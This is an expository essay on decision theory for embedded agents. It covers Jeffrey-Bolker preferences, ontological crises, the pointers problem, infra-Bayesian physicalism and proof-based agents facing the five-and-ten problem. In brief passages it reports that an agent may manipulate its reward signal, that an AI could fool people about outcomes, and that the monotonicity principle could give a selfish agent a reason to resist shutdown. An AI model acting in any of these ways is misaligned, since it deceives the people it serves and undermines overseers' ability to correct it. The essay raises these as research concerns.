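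Broome gives a reason to distinguish desirability from choice. Suppose you and your twin, who thinks much as you do, must each act nicely or nastily. You get 5 each if you are both nice and 1 each if you are both nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. If you are 90% sure that your twin will do whatever you do, acting nicely has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nastily has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Broome thinks you should act nastily if you care only about yourself, because you then get more whatever your twin does. But you would be right to be pleased to learn that you were going to act nicely. Much like Joyce, he defends the framework as a theory of how good things are, even if it is mistaken as a theory of what to do.

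People who take one box in Newcomb's problem would say that you should act nicely. The framework can't settle whether they're right, since both sides can accept the figures 4.5 and 1.6 and still disagree about whether to choose the larger one. Probabilities and desirabilities are therefore not enough to say what it means to control something.

### Whether the worlds come back

Demski emphasises that the framework doesn't require us to assume worlds exist. A world would be a maximally specific proposition, and an atomless algebra has none. Yet Broome introduces the same algebra by describing each proposition as a set of possible worlds.

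Both descriptions can be correct. Suppose a dart lands somewhere on a line between 0 and 1, and each proposition is that it landed in a particular region. If we ignore differences of zero length, we can divide every region further, so no proposition gives the dart's exact location. Our description of the example still includes the individual points, but the agent's preferences don't apply to any single one of them.

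In 1936, the mathematician Marshall Stone proved that we can represent the propositions in any Boolean algebra as sets of points. Each point assigns true or false to every proposition in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not", and each proposition corresponds to the set of points where it is true. So even if we start without worlds, we can construct something that resembles them.

We can often give these points utilities too. A point's utility is the number that the desirabilities of propositions true there approach as the propositions become more specific. In a complete algebra of the kind Bolker uses, this number exists at every point if there are limits to how good and how bad propositions can be. Averaging these utilities over the points in a proposition gives back its desirability. Bolker describes the utility function as a derivative of value with respect to probability, which is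 roughly the value added per unit of probability as one enlarges a proposition slightly. So Demski's claim would be wrong if it were that no utility function *exists* for such an agent.

However, these points may not be possible worlds. In the button example, "pressed on some day" is true at some points where "first pressed on day *n*" is false for every *n*. Stone's construction allows this because any finite number of these conditions can hold together. You can press the button on some day and not on any of the first thousand days, or the first million. The method above gives such a point a utility of 10, even though it is impossible to press a button without pressing it on a particular day.

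The utilities of points also don't explain the agent's preferences. Each point has probability zero, so changing one point's utility would not affect how the agent ranks any proposition. The agent may also be unable to calculate a point's utility, or even describe the point. The points also depend on what the agent can think about, so adding propositions about quarks to the algebra may split one point into many. Stone's theorem therefore doesn't restore reductive utility, in which worlds and their values are basic and determine how the agent values everything else.

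### Two sets of beliefs with the same preferences

Savage's theorem gives an agent exactly one probability function, whereas Bolker's usually allows many. Let us set the scale so that a proposition that is certain to be true has a desirability of 0. Then for a suitable constant *c*, the following numbers represent the same preferences as the original ones:

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + *c* × des(A))

des′(A) = des(A) / (1 + *c* × des(A))

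The constant is suitable if 1 + *c* × des(A) is positive for every proposition A. For example, suppose you think a sunny weekend and a wet one are equally likely, and every proposition has a desirability from −1 to 1 for you. Then *c* can be 0.5.

| | P | des | P′ | des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Wet | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

The transformation keeps desirabilities in the same order, so the ranking of propositions doesn't change. If we know only your preferences, we can't tell whether you are unsure about the weather or you expect sun and would hate rain.

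This affects only some probabilities. If a proposition has a desirability of 0, as a coin toss might if you don't care how it lands, its probability stays the same whatever *c* is. If there are no limits to how good or bad propositions can be, *c* has to be 0, and every probability is unique. Broome notes that it is hard to say in ordinary terms what is special about such unbounded preferences. Theories like Savage's exclude them because they would allow a St. Petersburg gamble, which has infinite expected utility because its prizes grow as fast as their probabilities shrink. Jeffrey's theory can allow them because each proposition keeps its own probability, so we can't assign prizes whatever probabilities we like.

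According to Bolker and Jeffrey, other theories determine probabilities more precisely than theirs because those theories use more preferences, including preferences about gambles that the agent thinks are causally impossible. Their own theory uses fewer preferences, so it doesn't determine a unique probability. The uniqueness of probabilities in Savage's theory also depends on an assumption about value, which is why Jones's bets on his firm's contract could mislead an observer about his beliefs.

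How much this matters depends on what probabilities are. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) describes an orthodox view on which probabilities and utilities are just mathematical constructs built from preferences. On that view, there may be no fact about whether your probability of sun is 0.5 or 0.75. Easwaran instead takes probabilities and utilities as basic and uses them to work out what an agent should prefer. If he is right, your probability of sun can be exactly 0.5 even though your preferences don't reveal it.

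If you always choose the act with the highest desirability, the difference between P and P′ never affects your choice, because both represent the same ranking. It can affect the choices of a causal decision theorist, who combines the probabilities of dependency hypotheses with the values of acts in a different way. Bradley extends Jeffrey's framework to conditional prospects, such as "if the traffic is light, I arrive on time". Preferences about these can determine a unique probability, but they require the agent to rank more prospects, so a supporter of austerity should ask whether the agent considers all of them possible.

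### A button connected to a random program

In a review of Demski's essay, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy calls Jeffrey and Bolker's framework interesting but the case for it weak. Kosoy isn't convinced that we need utility functions that no program can compute, and would rather understand the computable ones thoroughly before generalising. She also doubts that the framework handles uncomputable ones as easily as Demski suggests. The desirabilities in the button example were easy to calculate because we assumed a probability of 1/2 for never pressing it.

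In Kosoy's counterexample, someone chooses a computer program at random by tossing a fair coin for each of its digits. The button goes down on day *n* if and only if the program halts after *n* steps. We can calculate the probability of this for any day, because a program can read at most *n* digits in *n* steps, which leaves finitely many cases to check.

But the probability that the button *ever* goes down is the probability that a random program eventually halts. This number is *Chaitin's constant*, usually written Ω, and no program can compute it to arbitrary accuracy. Running programs for longer gives better lower bounds, but we can't tell in general how many of the programs still running will halt later. If we could calculate Ω accurately enough, we would know when to stop waiting for more programs to halt, and so could work out which programs halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no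 program can do this for all programs.

Before the first day, the desirability of being in this situation is 20Ω − 10. If someone offered an agent a sure payment worth 2 instead, it would have to determine whether Ω is greater than 0.6. Waiting doesn't make the calculation possible. If the button hasn't gone down in the first *n* days, the probability that it ever will is

(Ω − Ω*ₙ*) / (1 − Ω*ₙ*)

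where Ω*ₙ* is the probability that a random program halts within *n* steps. We can compute Ω*ₙ*, so if we could also compute this ratio, we could work out Ω. The agent can therefore have computable probabilities for every single day without being able to compute the one it needs.

Demski's essay contains the start of an answer, because he bases his view on *logical induction* more than on Bolker's axioms. Scott Garrabrant and others developed this method for assigning probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones that nobody has proved or disproved, and revising those probabilities as the computation continues. Logical induction allows an agent to be uncertain about what follows from what it knows, which Bolker's agent and Savage's idealised person can't be. It requires only that nobody can exploit the agent's expectations too easily by betting against them. The agent has no utility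 function, but treats its utility as an unknown quantity and estimates it. In Kosoy's example, the agent could have a definite estimate of Ω at every stage.

However, this estimate may never become correct. Demski says that logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs, even in the long run, about whether programs halt or people stop procrastinating. If waiting has some benefit, such an agent could put off pressing the button forever while still believing it will probably press it. Demski considers this belief coherent and compares it to believing in *nonstandard numbers*, which are larger than 1, 2, 3 and every other ordinary number. The agent would be assigning probability to something like Stone's strange points, where it presses the button but not on day 1, day 2 or any other ordinary day. He adds that the system's builders might strongly object to this behaviour, and he would like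 to know what feedback could prevent it.

Bolker's axioms don't allow this belief. In a complete algebra with continuous preferences, the probability of pressing the button on some day has to equal the sum of the probabilities for each day. In Kosoy's example, an agent can satisfy this condition only by using the exact value of Ω, which no program can compute, so any agent that a computer could run has to use estimates that violate it. Demski's easy calculation and Bolker's theorem therefore can't both apply in every case, and Kosoy is right to ask for a proof that agents with such estimates choose well.

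Kosoy agrees with Demski that a utility function on physical configurations is a problem for an agent whose understanding of physics changes. But she thinks Jeffrey and Bolker give at best a hint of a solution, because they don't specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions or how the desirabilities of those propositions should change with observation. She also thinks their framework isn't necessary, since her own theory, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, addresses the problem without giving up utility functions. Her point about language seems especially important, because an agent can value "the button goes down" without translating it into quarks, but it still needs a way to recognise the same event after it has changed its mind about what buttons are made of. Bolker's theorem applies to an algebra that is already fixed, so it doesn't determine which old propositions correspond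 to new ones, or whether their desirabilities should stay the same.

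## When the agent's physics changes and its old outcomes no longer exist

An agent's theory of the world can change so much that the outcomes it used to care about no longer appear in the theory. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its theory, temperature depends on how atoms move, so it can give a utility to every arrangement of moving atoms. The agent then adopts quantum theory, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all. It now predicts the world better, but it no longer believes in the things its utility function applies to.

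The agent has a function U that assigns a number to each state in its old model, O₀. It now believes in a new model, O₁, and U(*s*) is undefined for every state *s* in O₁. De Blanc calls these models *ontologies* and the agent's problem an *ontological crisis*. Dietrich's rules for agents who discover new outcomes don't help if none of the old outcomes exist in the new model.

People seem to cope with such crises. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid, and people still wanted warm houses after scientists gave up that theory. But it is hard to say what rule people follow, and de Blanc thinks we should find out.

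An agent could avoid the problem by valuing only its own observations, which stay defined when its physics changes. AIXI does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent want it to change the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

### De Blanc's map between two models

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent observes something that depends on that state. The old and new models have the same actions and observations, but their states can differ in number and kind.

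He looks for a function φ that translates each new state into probabilities for old states. The utility of a new state is then an average of old utilities:

U_new(*s*) = φ(*o*₁ given *s*) × U(*o*₁) + φ(*o*₂ given *s*) × U(*o*₂) + …

To find φ, he also uses a function ψ that translates old states into new ones, and he requires each model to simulate the other as well as possible. To predict an action's effect in the new model, the agent could translate its current state into the old model, work out the effect there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the prediction made directly in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and a state and its translation should lead to the same observations.

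He measures how far apart two predictions are by their *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D(P‖Q), which is the sum of P(*i*) × ln(P(*i*)/Q(*i*)) over all results *i*. It is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as Q gives less probability to results that P considers likely. Let T₀ and T₁ be the tables of probabilities for moving between states, with one pair of tables for each action, and let A₀ and A₁ be the tables of probabilities for observations. De Blanc chooses φ and ψ to minimise

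D(T₁‖ψT₀φ) + D(T₀‖φT₁ψ), added up over all actions, plus D(A₁‖A₀φ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ)

where D adds up the divergences for every starting state. His printed formula has an extra translation in each of the last two terms, but the tables then have the wrong sizes to multiply, and his description in words gives the version above.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random values and improved them step by step, and its best result in ten runs was this translation.

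| Cell in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end. The translation is imperfect because a four-cell corridor can't fully represent a five-cell one. If the agent moves right from cell 3, the new model puts it in cell 4. Translating into the old model and back gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36, which adds −ln 0.36, or about 1.02, to the total. Moving right from cell 5 adds nothing, because the agent stays where it is in both models.

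If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the new utilities would be 0, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. These are less obviously right. Perhaps the agent should want to be one step from the end, or perhaps a third of the way along, where the second cell was in the old model.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for finite models, would take too long for large ones, and doesn't cover agents whose sensors change. His program also found several solutions that no small adjustment could improve, so it might miss the best one.

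Matching states only by how they behave has a further problem. Suppose a sealed box contains a coin that never moves and that the agent never sees, and the agent wants it to show heads. The states "heads" and "tails" lead to the same observations and respond to actions in the same way, so swapping the two in translation gives a total of zero, the same as translating each as itself. The method could reverse the agent's preference even if the new model were identical to the old one. De Blanc requires that the labels on states make no difference, so he can't use the word "heads" to choose between the two translations.

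### Valuing things in one's own model

Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that what people value is mostly a function of latent variables in their own models of the world. Latent variables are things that people infer instead of observing directly. For example, your eyes respond to light, and you infer trees, cars and other people from it.

A person's values aren't a function of complete physical descriptions of the world, because people had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields. They also aren't a function of the person's estimates of the world, because you want other people to be happy, not just to look happy to you. You might also hope that someone who disappeared ten years ago is living well, even if you will never find out.

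This makes it hard for an AI to help someone whose model differs from its own. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks the person to rank them. If one world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, the person will rank it as highly as a peaceful world, and the AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. Asking the person to rank actions instead wouldn't solve this, because the person may not be able to predict the actions' effects or even understand the actions. For example, someone who lived before modern science couldn't have evaluated genetic engineering.

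The person's model may also contain things that don't exist. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with just believing that they are. The AI will make bad predictions if it uses this person's model, but the person's values may be undefined in a better one. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" means.

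Wentworth thinks that some latent variables do correspond to something. An alien with a very different model of the world could still notice that trees resemble one another and that studying one tells you about others. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) later gave conditions that guarantee such a correspondence. It considers two agents who make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain them with different latent variables. Roughly, if one agent's variable accounts for what separate parts of the world have in common, and you can work it out from different parts, it must be a function of the other agent's variables. The temperature of a well-mixed bath comes close to this, since any part of the water reveals it. The theorems hold approximately if the conditions do.

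This is a better answer than matching states by behaviour alone, because it identifies which variables we can expect to translate. But it assumes that the two agents make the same predictions, whereas people usually adopt new physics because it makes different ones. It also doesn't guarantee a translation for the happiness of ghosts or the coin in the sealed box.

*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) separates this mismatch between models from related problems, such as learning people's values from their behaviour and preventing a helper from manipulating them. Its example is depression. People talk about depression as one hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a group of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose people couldn't understand this, but an AI did, and its model had no single variable for depression. The AI should neither try to convince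 people that depression has been cured nor go back to their cruder model.

The AI could look for the best translation between the two models, but Demski objects that there might be no good one, and that in that case the AI shouldn't just use the least bad one. He suggests looking at the problem from the person's side. You can believe that a brilliant psychiatrist judges how depressed someone is more accurately than you do, without sharing the psychiatrist's theory. Likewise, the AI should use models that people would judge, by their own standards, to track what they care about. In this example, the models must track how depressed someone actually is rather than people's opinions of it, or the AI could succeed by fooling them.

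Demski also gives a harder version of the ghost example. Suppose you justify honesty, hard work and not murdering your relatives by saying that these values please your ancestors' ghosts. If you learn that there are no ghosts, you needn't worry about making them unhappy, but that doesn't settle what happens to these values. You might keep them, abandon them, or keep only those you would have had anyway. Someone could predict which you would do, but you might not trust your own reaction and might want time to think about it.

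An agent that revises its physics without outside help could apply the same idea to itself, using the standards it already has to judge whether its new model tracks temperature better. This seems close to what scientists did with heat. It works less well when those standards depend on the old model, as they do for someone whose whole morality rests on a belief in ghosts.

### Valuing computations instead of physical states

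Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, keep the utility function but change what it applies to. They reject translating new physical states into old ones because this resembles a *bridge rule*, which connects a physical theory to what an agent observes. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy gives the example of an AI that describes the world through its camera. A covered camera has no special importance in physics, but "all the pixels are black" is a simple event in the AI's description. So if someone throws a towel over the camera, the AI may seriously consider that the laws of physics have changed.

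Kosoy and Appel argue that an agent that translates physics into paperclips would have the same trouble with "all the paperclips are red". This is a good objection if each hypothesis about the world includes its own translation. It seems weaker against de Blanc's translation, which follows from the two models by a fixed rule.

They propose valuing computations instead. On this view, a person's life matters because of the computation their brain carries out, whatever the brain is made of. A program that multiplies 7 by 9 is the same program in any physics, so it stays the same if physicists change their minds about electrons. The theory has four parts.

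- The agent has beliefs about what programs output. It can't run every program, so it is uncertain about many of them.
- It holds these beliefs jointly with its beliefs about physics. For example, it expects the number on a working calculator's screen to match the output of the calculation.
- A rule called the *bridge transform* determines which programs the physical world runs. Roughly, the world runs a program if some physical fact would have been different had the program's output been different.
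- The agent has a *loss*, which is like a utility with the sign reversed. It depends only on what programs output and which of them the world runs.

The agent also uses this rule to find itself. As Kosoy explains to Filan, it looks for places in the world where its own source code is running and expects to observe the inputs that the code receives there.

Let *y* be a list of the outputs of all programs, *x* a physical state, and α the set of lists that the physical facts leave open. The true list *y* must be in α. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) uses 7 × 9 as an example. If every list in α gives 63 for 7 × 9, the world runs this calculation. If the lists disagree, nobody has ever entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

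The bridge transform turns beliefs about *y* and *x* into beliefs about *y*, α and *x*. It accepts a belief θ about all three if θ gives weight only to cases where *y* is in α and also passes a test for every function *s* that changes lists into lists. In the test, we replace *y* with *s*(*y*) throughout θ, leave α and *x* alone, and delete every case where *s*(*y*) is outside α. What remains, ignoring α, must be a belief about *y* and *x* that the agent allowed at the start. So we can change the outputs of programs freely as long as we preserve what can be learned about them from the physical facts.

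Suppose there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and a screen shows its output. If *y* = 0 and the screen shows 0, α can't be {0, 1}, because changing *y* to 1 would give a program that outputs 1 and a screen that shows 0, which the agent thinks is impossible. So α must be {0}, and the world runs the program.

If the screen shows 0 whatever the program outputs, α = {0, 1} passes the test, so the world may not run the program. But α = {0} also passes, because changing *y* to 1 puts it outside α, where there is nothing to check. So the transform can establish that the world runs a program but can't establish that it doesn't.

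There are also intermediate cases. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 1 and 0.2 if it outputs 0. By one of Kosoy and Appel's results, the probability that the world doesn't run the program is then at most 1 − (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.3.

These beliefs are *infra-Bayesian*, meaning the agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one and chooses the policy that minimises its worst expected loss over the set. A single distribution wouldn't work, because if the agent gave outputs 0 and 1 a probability of exactly 0.5 each, changing every 0 to 1 would produce a belief it doesn't hold. This means α = {0, 1} would always fail the test, and the agent would have to conclude that the world runs the program, whatever the screen did.

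An agent can use this theory to keep its old values when its physics changes. Suppose it wants diamonds, which it defines in classical physics. Kosoy and Appel propose that it write that physics as a program that calculates how arrangements of atoms develop. A history containing diamonds is then real if the world runs this program from the right starting conditions. The agent can still value diamonds if classical physics turns out to be false, because it cares about the program's outputs. Kosoy and Appel work out the details for an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. Gliders are patterns that move across the grid.

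It is less clear that the real world runs such a program if the old physics was wrong. Kosoy and Appel suggest leaving parts of an incomplete theory unspecified, but don't know how to handle theories that involve chance. Asked about her physical states, Kosoy wrote that they aren't meant to solve the problem. The theory solves it with the claim that the correct ontology consists of the outputs of programs and the facts about which programs run.

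### The monotonicity principle

Because the agent can never rule out that the world runs a particular program, its loss has to obey the *monotonicity principle*. For given outputs, the loss can't be higher when the world runs more programs.

Kosoy illustrates this with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Suppose that the red room is painful.

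| The agent experiences | Loss it would like to use | Loss it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| both rooms | 6 | 6 |
| only the green room | 0 | 6 |
| only the red room | 10 | 10 |
| neither room | 5 | 10 |

The agent would rather experience nothing than only the red room, but it minimises its worst expected loss, and when it seems to experience nothing, it can't rule out that the world also runs the program for the red room. Kosoy and Appel prove that such an agent acts as if the loss in each case were the highest loss in that case or any case where the world runs additional programs. It therefore treats having no experiences as no better than pain, and won't give up anything to avoid experiencing the red room as well as the green one.

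The principle rules out some ordinary preferences. Someone who obeys it and cares only about their own experiences cannot prefer death to torture. Nor can anyone who obeys it think it bad to create an extra copy of themselves who will suffer, prefer an empty universe to one that contains only misery, or regret the creation of a separate world full of pain. Under the principle, the worst outcome for an agent that cares about others is the destruction of everything that matters to it.

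Kosoy and Appel find this odd and consider four responses, starting with the one they think most plausible.

- Humans may not reason as perfect physicalists, since evolution didn't require it.
- The formalism may be wrong.
- People may never be certain that death ends all experience, so what looks like a preference for death may really be a belief about what follows it.
- We may have to accept the principle.

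The suggestion about death seems the least convincing, because many people who are sure that death is the end would still choose it over endless torture. In a review a year later, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. The principle could also cause practical problems, since a selfish agent that obeyed it would have a reason to resist being shut down.

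### Removing the principle

Ogren presents a version of the theory without the principle and credits the mathematics to Kosoy. The new rule, the *conservative* bridge transform, starts with the beliefs that the original transform allows and keeps those in which the world runs as little computation as possible, plus any others needed for consistency. If the screen always shows 0 and the agent knows nothing about the output, the agent now concludes that the world doesn't run the program. It can then use the losses in the middle column of the table. It also no longer has to judge a situation by its best-off copy, as selfish agents do in the original theory.

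This has a drawback, which Ogren shows with a small example. Suppose there are two possible outputs and only one possible physical state. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that physics has no connection with it, and therefore that the world doesn't run the program. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the world does run the program. Learning the output has added a possibility that the agent had excluded, which never happens with the original transform.

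In this case the change of mind may be reasonable. Kosoy and Appel point out that an agent is part of the physical world, so once it has learned a fact about a program, the physical world contains that fact. But they had considered a similar repair in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning, including when an agent moves to a more detailed physics. For example, an agent might describe an object as a grey box and conclude that it runs no programs, then describe it atom by atom and find that it is a computer simulating someone in pain. The original rule avoids this reversal by never excluding the simulation. Ogren regards the lack of a theory of learning as the biggest remaining gap, so it isn't yet known how much the repair would interfere with learning.

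### What stays fixed when the description changes

Each proposal needs something that the old and new descriptions share. We can compare the proposals by how they handle the temperature of a room, which nearly everyone thinks survives the change to quantum theory, and the happiness of ghosts, which may have no counterpart in any new theory.

| | What stays fixed | Temperature | Happiness of ghosts |
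|---|---|---|---|
| De Blanc | the agent's observations and actions | matches states with the same thermometer readings and response to heating | assigned to the best match, however poor |
| Wentworth | patterns in the world that both models capture | probably corresponds to something | probably corresponds to nothing |
| Demski | the person's standards for judging models | whatever they would accept as a better measure | depends on what they would conclude after careful thought |
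| Kosoy and Appel | programs and their outputs | depends on whether the world runs the old theory's program | if the world runs no such program, the worst outcome |

The last entry follows from the original version of the theory, in which losing everything one values is always the worst case. A person who learned that ghosts don't exist would have to regard this as at least as bad as a world full of miserable ghosts.

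Programs are the most secure of these foundations, because no discovery in physics can change what a program outputs. But an agent can rely on them only if everything it values depends on which programs run. The loss doesn't depend on how often the world runs a program, so two identical lives of pain seem to count the same as one. Someone who thinks two are worse can't express this even with the conservative transform.

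## A world program with no inputs, and how an agent can control it

An agent that values what a program outputs, as Kosoy and Appel propose, needs some way to influence that output. Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, argues that an agent inside a program can control it even if the program has no inputs and its code alone determines what it returns. An embedded agent is in much the same position, since nobody outside the world can feed in a different action and see what happens.

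### Three programs for Newcomb's problem

Nesov starts from a program that Vladimir Slepnev wrote for Newcomb's problem. The agent is a program without inputs that returns 1 to take only the opaque box and 2 to take both. Slepnev's `world` program has two steps.

1. It runs the agent to make the prediction. If the agent returns 2, it leaves the opaque box empty, and otherwise it puts in $1,000,000.
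2. It runs the agent again to make the choice. It returns the contents of the opaque box, plus $1,000 if the agent returns 2.

We could copy the agent's code into the two places where `world` runs the agent. The result would be one long program that takes no inputs and returns the same number every time.

Nesov changes `world2` so that another program, `agent2`, makes the prediction. `agent2` always returns the same number as the agent, but its code may look nothing like the agent's. If the agent searched `world2` for copies of itself, it would find only the one that makes the choice, and might conclude that it doesn't control the prediction.

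In `world3`, this mistake is even easier to make. The program takes the agent's choice as an input but still uses `agent2` for the prediction. Its payoffs match the usual table with columns "full" and "empty", so an agent that thinks its decision affects only the input will return 2. But `agent2` then also returns 2, so the agent gets $1,000. The payoffs of $0 and $1,001,000 can never occur.

Nesov addresses this by giving the agent a problem with no marked input. If we feed the agent's output into `world3` and treat the result as a single program, we get `world2` again. The agent then has to work out how the payoff depends on its decision.

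A causal decision theorist could reply that it is right to mark the input, because it is the only part of the problem that the agent's act can causally affect. The programs don't settle that dispute, but they show that the same constant program can correspond to different functions from acts to outcomes, depending on which part of it we label "the act".

### Choosing by proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on timeless decision theory had already suggested that a decision can affect the world through more places than the agent's own location. In 2009, Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent infers these dependencies automatically, using an unspecified "mathematical intuition module". Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) used a search for proofs instead. Nesov calls this influence *ambient control*, because the agent can exert it from anywhere in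 the world where its decision has consequences that it can infer.

Slepnev's agent has the source code of the world and of itself. It chooses in three steps.

1. It goes through all proofs up to some maximum length, looking for statements of the form "if the agent returns X, the world returns Y".
2. It picks the statement with the highest Y.
3. It returns the X in that statement.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent soon proves "if the agent returns 1, the world returns 1,000,000" and "if the agent returns 2, the world returns 1,000". The proofs are short because they don't depend on how the agent works. In `world2`, the agent also has to prove that `agent2` always returns the same number it does. It then returns 1 and gets the million. Nesov calls the pair of statements a *moral argument* for returning 1, because proving them justifies the action.

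"If" has its logical meaning here, so "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Because the agent returns 1, every statement that begins "if the agent returns 2" is true, including "if the agent returns 2, the world returns a billion". Logicians call such statements *vacuously* true. The statement the agent acts on isn't vacuous, because the agent makes its first half true by returning 1, and the world then has to return the million.

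The agent never finds a proof of the statement about a billion. If it did, it would return 2, the world would return 1,000, and the agent would have proved something false. This can't happen if its axioms are true.

For a similar reason, the options the agent rejects appear consistent. Suppose it proved that returning 2 leads to 1,000 and also that returning 2 leads to 2,000. The world can't return both, so this would prove that the agent doesn't return 2. Anything can be proved from a false assumption, so a few more steps would prove that returning 2 leads to a billion, and the agent would return 2 after all. So the agent finds only one consequence for each action, unless its search ends before those extra steps. It seems to be comparing two possible worlds, although one of them contradicts the world program's code.

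Slepnev sees this as progress in explaining what "could" means for a deterministic agent that has its own complete source code. He thinks it explains only how an agent can consider its own options, and expects it to "fail miserably" if one agent reasons about another in the same way. A reader of his essay pointed out that the argument guarantees that the statement the agent acts on will come true, but doesn't show that the world would have returned 1,000 if the agent had returned 2. That claim has no clear meaning here beyond the fact that the search found a certain proof. The agent's list looks like Savage's table of what each act would lead to, but only the row for the act the agent takes has to describe what actually happens.

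### Why the agent can't know its choice in advance

The method fails if the agent finds out too early what it will do. Suppose it proves, with time left, that it will return 1. It can then prove that it doesn't return 2, and therefore that returning 2 leads to a billion. It returns 2, which contradicts what it proved. So a consistent agent with time for these extra steps never proves what it will do.

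The agent also must not learn the outcome. If it knew that the world program returns 1,000,000 and proved that the agent returning 2 leads to 1,000, it could again conclude that it doesn't return 2, with the same result.

We have just worked out that the agent returns 1, but the agent can't use our argument, because we assumed that its axioms are consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. A more laborious proof traces the agent's program step by step until it returns 1. The agent could find this proof, because it uses only the agent's own axioms, so the agent has to decide before it reaches it.

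People seem to handle predictions about their own actions better than Slepnev's agent does. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) discusses "happy cases", in which you predict that you will do what you have strong reason to do. If Slepnev's agent proved such a prediction with time left to search, it would have a proof that doing something else would make it rich.

### A proof that ten dollars is worth nothing

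Demski and Garrabrant also give their choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill to an agent that reasons by proof, and this agent takes the five. The world returns the value of whichever bill the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form

"if I take the five, the world returns *x*, and if I take the ten, the world returns *y*"

where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

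Such a proof can exist even though the ten is worth more. Let P be the statement "if I take the five, the world returns 5, and if I take the ten, the world returns 0". The agent can reason as follows.

1. Suppose P has a proof. If I search for long enough, I will find it.
2. I will then take the five, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. The world will return 5, so the first half of P will be true.
4. I won't take the ten, so the second half will be vacuously true.
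5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.

By *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system of this kind that can prove "if P has a proof, P is true" can also prove P. The agent can prove that conditional by looking at its own code and the world's, so it can prove P. It finds the proof and takes the five.

The agent has proved a true statement, that taking the ten "leads to" nothing. The statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten, and the agent doesn't take it because of the proof. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent's behaviour makes the statement true.

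This agent is slightly rigged, since the only thing a proof can make it do is take the five. An agent that looked for any proof comparing the two bills, starting with the shortest, would take the ten, because the non-spurious proofs are very short. But if the world is harder to predict, those proofs get longer while the spurious ones hardly change in length, so the agent may find a spurious one first.

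Slepnev's agent avoids the mistake in this case by comparing all the proofs it finds. It quickly proves that taking the ten returns 10. It would take the five only if it proved that doing so returns at least 10, and taking the five would then make that statement false. This protection requires the proof for the ten to be short enough to find. It also depends on how the agent uses its proofs. In a discussion of a different agent, under *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, one participant says that the problem returns if that agent stops at the first proof, and that nobody knows whether it returns if the agent searches proofs up to a maximum length.

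*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* records the objection that the five-and-ten problem arises only because people use the logical "if" in place of the "if" in "what would happen if I took the ten?". This diagnosis seems right, but we would still need an account of the second "if". Gibbard and Harper's counterfactuals, for example, don't specify how an agent should evaluate an action that contradicts its own code.

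### Doing what you have proved you won't do

A simple rule blocks the spurious proof. Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether it can prove, for each option, that it won't take that option. If it finds such a proof, it takes that option immediately. This is called the *chicken rule*, because the agent plays chicken with the universe, or the *diagonal rule*, because it resembles Turing's argument about the halting problem.

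If the agent's axioms are true, the rule never takes effect, because applying it would make a proved statement false. But having the rule changes what the agent can prove. Suppose P had a proof. The agent can also prove that taking the ten returns 10, and the world can't return both 0 and 10, so the agent could prove that it won't take the ten. The rule would then make it take the ten, and P would be false. The argument from Löb's theorem therefore fails, because it needs the step from "P has a proof" to "I take the five".

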